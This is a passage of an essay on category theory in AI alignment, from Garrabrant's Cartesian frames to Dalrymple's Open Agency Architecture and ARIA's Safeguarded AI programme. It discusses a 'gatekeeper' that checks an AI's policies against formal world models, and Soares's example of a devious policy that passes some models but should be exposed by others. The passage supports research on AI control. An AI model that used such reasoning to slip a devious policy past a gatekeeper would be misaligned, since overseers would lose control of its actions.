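In 2021 Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, connected Cartesian frames to his own "generalised models", which describe possible worlds by their features and assign them probabilities. Armstrong treated the agent's option, the environment's option and the resulting world as three features, and gave non-zero probability to exactly the combinations that appear in the frame's table. A functor recovers the frame by discarding the probabilities, so many models correspond to one frame.

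Armstrong also tried to show that every morphism between frames comes from a morphism between models, but his argument has a gap. It gives each of the second agent's options the combined probability of the first agent's options that map to it, so an option that nothing maps to gets zero probability, which his definition doesn't allow. This happens even in the simple morphism from the two-row umbrella table to the four-row one, where "carry only if it rains" gets zero. Allowing zero probabilities for unused options looks like an easy fix.

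Even when repaired, this correspondence is not a new result about agents, and Armstrong did not use it to prove anything new about control, observation or subagents. In his example, an agent thinks about red or green and either stays at home or goes for a walk, where there may be bears. The models can go from a table that records the colour to one that ignores it, but so can frames. The translation is still much more exact than the analogies between fields that some defenders of category theory offer, because it preserves composition. It could also help someone add probabilities to Cartesian frames, which have none.

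### Readers' doubts and Garrabrant's next theory

Shah warned readers of the Alignment Newsletter not to expect a result that would help them find agents inside a neural network. A frame assumes free choice, so it does not apply directly to deterministic physical laws. The definition of observation is also all or nothing, so an agent that lacks just one of the conditional policies required for a property does not observe that property at all. Shah still thought the theory made real conceptual progress, and liked being able to compare different ways of drawing the boundary between an agent and its environment.

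Shah judges foundational work partly by whether its main results can be explained without esoteric notation. Cartesian frames did very well on this test, and Shah could reconstruct convincing arguments for many of the theorems while skipping most of the proofs. Another reader rederived most of the properties in terms of rows and columns. This reflects well on the theory but weakens the case that it needs categories. Shah found the general definition of a subagent, where categories matter most, so unintuitive that the summary omits it.

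A third reader was formalising the results in higher-order logic so that a computer could check them. The category of all frames was too big to represent, so the reader asked whether infinite frames were needed. Garrabrant had mostly been imagining finite frames.

Garrabrant intended the theory to replace the standard picture of an agent that exchanges actions and observations with its environment over time. In that picture, time, inputs and outputs are basic, and he wanted to derive them. In AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, a 2021 podcast interview, he said he was unsatisfied with the result because a frame still assumes that the agent's choice and the environment's choice can vary independently and that together they determine the world. He thought this structure should also be derived from something simpler.

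That led him to finite factored sets. A factored set is a set of possibilities with a list of questions, where each combination of answers picks out exactly one possibility. The questions "Is it raining?" and "Is there an umbrella?" factor the four umbrella worlds, and so do "Is it raining?" and "Does the umbrella suit the weather?". Garrabrant uses factored sets to work out which facts are independent of each other and which come earlier in time.

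Under the categorical definition, C is a subagent of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ factors through D. Garrabrant told AXRP that this definition was "kind of opaque, but very short", and that he had justified it partly by its agreement with the more intuitive one. It proved useful because it suggested a counterpart for factored sets, in which learning what C does reveals nothing more about the world once one knows what D does. In the example, anyone who knows whether the pair has an umbrella learns nothing more about the outcome by asking what Alice brought. The new definition treats C and the world symmetrically, unlike the old one, and Garrabrant suspected that something might have been lost.

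The definition that readers found hardest also gave Garrabrant an idea for his next theory, factored sets. That helped his research, but it is still some way from helping AI safety. Garrabrant sometimes thought that this kind of work would not be useful and that he should do something else. At other times he found that more practical questions, such as how to tell what a system is optimising for, depended on the same unsolved problems. The theory of factored sets is not written in the language of category theory. Garrabrant thought that converting it would be a good direction, but listed this among the projects he expected to leave to other people.

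## Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture and the programme that followed

David Dalrymple wanted to use category theory for engineering, whereas Garrabrant had used it to say what an agent is. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a LessWrong post from late 2022, Dalrymple proposed that people and AI systems together write a formal model of the world that human experts can still read, along with a list of harms to avoid. Another AI would look for a policy (a rule for choosing actions), and a program would try to prove that the policy keeps the probability of each harm low. Only a policy with such a proof would run in the real world, and only for a limited time. Dalrymple intended this as a stopgap, to end the period of greatest danger without settling what humanity ultimately wants. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, Kolly and Segerie relay his analogy that people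 can protect their hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels, even if they know nothing about music.

The plan uses category theory for two purposes. The first is to provide a single language for different kinds of models. In a power grid, for example, switches open and close, voltages vary continuously and demand is partly random, and engineers describe each with different mathematics. Kolly and Segerie list seven formalisms that Dalrymple hoped to unify, including Markov chains and several kinds of random differential equation. The language also has to connect models at different scales. A robot in a room normally needs no model of molecules, but it does if somebody is running a chemistry experiment there. The second purpose is to combine probability with uncertainty that has no probabilities attached, often called Knightian uncertainty.

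### A coin and an adversary

Suppose an adversary is trying to match a fair coin. If it guesses before the flip and says "heads" with probability g, it matches with probability g/2 + (1 − g)/2 = 1/2, whatever g is. If it sees the coin first, it can match with any probability from 0 to 1. A safety guarantee therefore has to keep track of what each party knows when it chooses.

A credal set can record this. *Imprecise Probability I*, a LessWrong post, defines it as a closed, convex set of probability distributions ("convex" means that it contains every mixture of its members). Each event has a lower and an upper probability, the smallest and largest that any member gives it. For a match, both are 1/2 if the adversary guesses early, but 0 and 1 if the adversary sees the coin. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, generalises such sets and evaluates each policy by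 its worst case. In recent comments Dalrymple calls an adversarially chosen coin "an exit from probability entirely". He grants that one can put probabilities on the adversary's policies instead, but argues that this leaves no consistent probability for the coin.

In the 2022 post he calls convex sets "the canonical monad" for combining the two kinds of uncertainty. A monad, in this setting, is a kind of uncertainty together with a way to flatten two rounds of it into one. A lottery whose prizes are lottery tickets flattens into a single lottery, and a choice between menus flattens into one longer menu. To chain steps that involve both chance and choice, one would like a rule that turns a lottery over menus into a menu of lotteries, which category theorists call a distributive law. The rule must be a natural transformation, so that merging outcomes before applying it gives the same result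 as merging them afterwards. If every menu has one item, the rule must give just the lottery over those items. If the lottery always yields the same menu, the rule must give a menu of certainties, one for each item.

No such rule exists if the menus are ordinary sets. Suppose the adversary sees the coin and then says "heads" or "tails". One can take any menu of lotteries the rule gives for this full game, keep only part of each outcome, and compare the result with the simple cases.

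| Part of the outcome kept | What the menu of lotteries must become |
|---|---|
| How the coin landed | A single lottery: heads or tails, half each |
| What the adversary said | Two certainties: "heads", or "tails" |
| Whether the two match | Two certainties: a match, or a miss |

So in every lottery on the menu, the coin is fair, the adversary always says the same thing, and the adversary either always matches or always misses. But someone who always says the same thing matches a fair coin half the time, so no lottery can meet all three conditions. The menu can't be empty either, because it has to produce the fair coin. Gordon Plotkin proved this result, and Daniele Varacca and Glynn Winskel published it in 2006.

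The contradiction disappears if menus must be convex. If we record only whether the call matched, the menu now contains a certain match, a certain miss and every mixture of the two, so it allows for an adversary who always says "heads". In 2020 Alexandre Goy and Daniela Petrişan derived convex sets from a weakened distributive law, which no longer requires a fixed menu to return only certainties.

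This is a real but limited payoff. People had used convex sets for decades, and Dalrymple acknowledges that many had rediscovered them. Category theory contributed a reason to include the mixtures and a proof that plain sets fail, both of which came from asking when two monads combine. The result matters to designers of modelling languages, who need a model to mean the same thing whether a user simplifies it before or after a step. It matters less to anyone who only wants a worst-case bound, because adding mixtures never changes the smallest or largest probability of an event.

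"Canonical" is also slightly too strong. Dalrymple now uses a broader notion of belief that need not be convex. One of his examples is the belief that whatever Bob said is probably wrong. If Bob says that a coin is fair, this belief might allow a 40% or a 60% chance of heads but not their average, 50%, because that is what Bob said.

### Objections to the plan as a whole

Most criticism of the plan would apply equally to a version without category theory. Kolly and Segerie report Dalrymple's view that the world model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider and would need nothing below the level of quantum chemistry. A chemist with years of experience in such simulations, commenting on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, objected to the second point because simulating the quantum behaviour of atomic nuclei in a cube one nanometre across can take days on hundreds of cores. In the same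 discussion, a reader described the model as a very coarse projection of the world, not a full simulation. A coarse model would be easier to build, but it helps only if it still includes the dangers. The chemist did not think the objection ruled out the plan, because people could have the AI propose experiments and then carry them out themselves under tight security.

Others doubted the proofs. One commenter asked for a modest guarantee, that a computer's screen truthfully shows which programs are running, and wondered whether the model would have to contain every undiscovered security flaw. Someone replied that a checker could reject any action that might exploit a flaw, without knowing what the flaws are. The commenter agreed that this sounded easier but doubted that anyone could soon make it work for an AI that does useful things. Kolly and Segerie are more hopeful because the largest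 neural networks that researchers could verify grew from about a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022, but they note that checks on agents trained by trial and error still worked only in simple environments.

Kolly and Segerie also thought the plan would require the major laboratories to agree to stop building larger models for at least a year. A sceptical reviewer on LessWrong doubted that this was politically feasible. The reviewer also found it implausible that the method could certify a robot factory, which seemed a minimal test of usefulness.

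### Objections that bear on the mathematics

In a comment on Dalrymple's post, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute restated part of the plan using a standard thought experiment, in which an AI must put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, and do nothing else of consequence. People build many models of the world, and a prover looks for a policy that probably succeeds in all of them. A dangerous policy should fail because at least one model shows what it is really doing. Soares observed that the plan depends heavily on the convex sets, which have to be wide enough to expose bad policies and narrow enough to let some reasonable policy pass. If this is possible, he argued, there should be a minimal toy example that clearly shows only a new, milder kind of optimisation passing. According to Soares, Dalrymple agreed and said it was on his list of things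 to demonstrate.

Suppose the limit on harm is 5%. A cautious policy causes harm with probability 1% in one model and 3% in another, while a devious one causes it with probability 0.1% in the first and 40% in the second. Only the cautious policy stays under the limit in both. Mixing the models equally gives 2% and about 20%, and no mixture can be worse for a policy than the worst of the original models. So convexity rules out no policy here that the original models don't already rule out. The result depends on including the second model and leaving out models so extreme that even the cautious policy fails. Category theory doesn't help with that choice, which is why the toy example would have been so informative.

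Kolly and Segerie pointed out that the plan needs many experts to review the world model, but these experts may not understand the language it is written in. Kosoy had said that only three people in the world fully understood the original series of posts on infra-Bayesianism. As a partial answer, Kolly and Segerie cited AlgebraicJulia, software meant to make categorical modelling usable by non-mathematicians. In reply to a similar worry, Dalrymple wrote that people already manage very large formal objects, and that at least three people have reviewed each of several billion lines of code at Google. He also hoped that good formal descriptions would be surprisingly short, and warned against relying on a language model's summary instead of the formal text.

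These replies are partly convincing. An engineer can use a compiler without understanding how it works, and "at most 5% in every one of these models" is a readable claim. But reviewers would still have to understand what each model leaves out, and user-friendly software can hide those omissions as easily as show them.

The sceptical reviewer also criticised the order of the work. As far as the reviewer knew, most of the technical effort had gone into mathematical fundamentals, for example by funding logicians and category theorists. The reviewer thought it would have been better to build minimal prototypes to find out early whether the most doubtful assumptions failed, as the reviewer expected. This is a clear example of the complaint about building foundations before small examples, but it was not the reviewer's main disagreement with the plan.

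A second review is harder to dismiss because it comes from a supporter, one of the explanation's two authors. Their roadmap had set out early projects for the third quarter of 2023. More than a year later, the reviewer judged that the theory of the modelling language was still in progress, with "a massive team of mathematicians" on it. Nobody had built the planned heuristics for the proof search, or the toy "infra-Bayesian Super Mario" that was to come before a model of a power grid. The reviewer argued that the toy should have existed by then if it was simple, and that it was worth knowing if it was not. Mainly because there were no prototypes, the reviewer did not recommend this kind of research to policymakers. The reviewer still praised Dalrymple's success in raising money and building a coalition, and called his plan the only one that could safely use a very powerful AI to end the period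 of greatest danger.

A reader who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy for six months could not tell what an infra-Bayesian Super Mario would be, and neither could Kosoy. The reader was worried that the one part of the plan they knew something about seemed to be nonsense. Another commenter guessed that the phrase meant running the whole safety procedure inside a video game, and later found a funding call for something close to that, with Atari games as an example.

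A simple version could offer two routes, one across a platform that collapses one time in ten and the other past an enemy that moves however it likes. The platform route guarantees a 90% chance of survival, while the other guarantees nothing, so a worst-case planner takes the platform. A game this small would clear up the confusion, but it would not show that the method scales.

Dalrymple agreed with another commenter that the work should start with worlds far simpler than ours. The case for starting with the language is that a poor choice might be hard to undo. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), argues that committing to any one existing modelling language would limit applications too early. But a prototype does not have to be permanent, and Kolly and Segerie's annex, much of which Dalrymple wrote, proposed starting with PRISM, an existing language for probabilistic models.

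### From a gatekeeper to a toolkit

Dalrymple became a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where he could pursue the plan. The £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would check other AIs' actions against a formal model, and to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only with a gatekeeper in place.

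ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on tooling lists 22 theory projects. Baez described nine of them as category theory, and at least two more have categorical subjects. Sam Staton's team at Oxford uses categorical probability to study bounds on unsafe behaviour. David Jaz Myers and colleagues at Topos work on double categories, which Baez and Courser also used. The sceptical reviewer was right that ARIA funded a good deal of category theory, but it also funded other work, including Kosoy's learning theory and several projects on more conventional verification.

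The theory teams are meant to produce one "dissertation-length definition" of languages for models, safety requirements and proofs. It is unclear how close they are. In the April 2026 slides *Philosophical Applied Category Theory*, Corfield, a philosopher whose work the programme funds, lists seven candidate languages, asks which to promote, and suggests that people may need to use several. Dalrymple, who is still developing a framework of this kind, says that the syntax is most of the work.

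In November 2025, the programme dropped its plan to give £18 million to a single organisation to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper, and the money went to tooling instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon, and that the selection would probably have ended with no winner. He suggested that the first demonstration could be a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations or air traffic control systems.

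Nora Ammann later replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became the programme's technical adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme dropped a planned second round of applications in areas such as energy and turned mainly to cybersecurity. In a May 2026 thesis, Ammann concedes that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The turn to cybersecurity makes many objections to the original plan less pressing, since a firewall does not require a model of the whole world, but it also removes much of the original reason for the work, which was to keep an AI of any ability under control.

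The commitment to category theory remained. Ammann writes that the bet is on "categorical and diagrammatic foundations". The argument is that program syntax trees, electronic circuits and many other formal models are diagrams in the categorical sense, so a single system can store, combine and check them. Category theory is one of five sources of ideas for the supporting software, alongside databases, version control, proof assistants and compilers.

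Ammann compares the most ambitious version of the aim to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the theory of tables behind the database language SQL. Codd's model is a fair precedent for putting theory first, but it fitted into one article, and within a few years IBM had a team building a working database based on it.

In Ammann's version, the heaviest users would be AI agents, which can cope with notation that people find forbidding. This answers part of Kolly and Segerie's worry, but Ammann recognises that people must still carefully audit the safety requirements and assumptions, since trust rests on these once machines write and check the proofs. They have to judge whether a statement such as "the risk is no higher than if the system did nothing" captures the danger they care about.

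### What the funded teams have delivered

The best candidate for a useful theorem is in an April 2026 paper by Matteo Capucci and Myers on combining Lyapunov functions. Ammann includes the paper in the programme's reading list. A Lyapunov function is a certificate of stability. It assigns each state of a system a number that falls until the system comes to rest, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Certificates for the parts of a system do not automatically give one for the whole.

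For example, let x and y be the amounts by which two neighbouring rooms are too warm. Each room alone returns to its target, but each also warms the other, so x changes at the rate −x + ky and y at the rate −y + kx. The sum x² + y² changes at the rate −2x² − 2y² + 4kxy, which is never more than −2(1 − k)(x² + y²). If k is between 0 and 1, the sum falls and both rooms settle. If k is greater than 1 and both start too warm by the same amount, they heat each other without limit. So each room's certificate has to include an assumption about its neighbour, and the paper deals with this "assume-guarantee" reasoning.

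A guarantee for a large machine could well depend on a result like this. But control engineers have combined certificates in similar ways since the 1960s, so category theory's contribution would have to be covering many kinds of system at once.

Topos has produced the most software, including CatColab, which is on Ammann's reading list. An excerpt on Planet Musings describes related work on epidemics and, more recently, invasive species. These are real applications, and the software directly uses categorical constructions. But the main epidemiological package dates from 2022, before the programme began, and none of this work concerns AI safety.

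ARIA's most prominently featured application is in pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models, and is working with industrial partners on tools to get more drugs delivered on time. Nothing in ARIA's account suggests that the work required category theory.

Ammann cites an earlier American military project as evidence that formal verification can protect real systems. The project's verified software withstood sustained attacks, including on a piloted helicopter. One component was seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers proved it correct in ordinary higher-order logic. In 2026 ARIA invited teams to build and verify security-critical components, and others to attack them. A verified firewall would be a success for formal methods, but it would count in favour of category theory only if the new toolkit made the job easier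 than existing proof assistants do.
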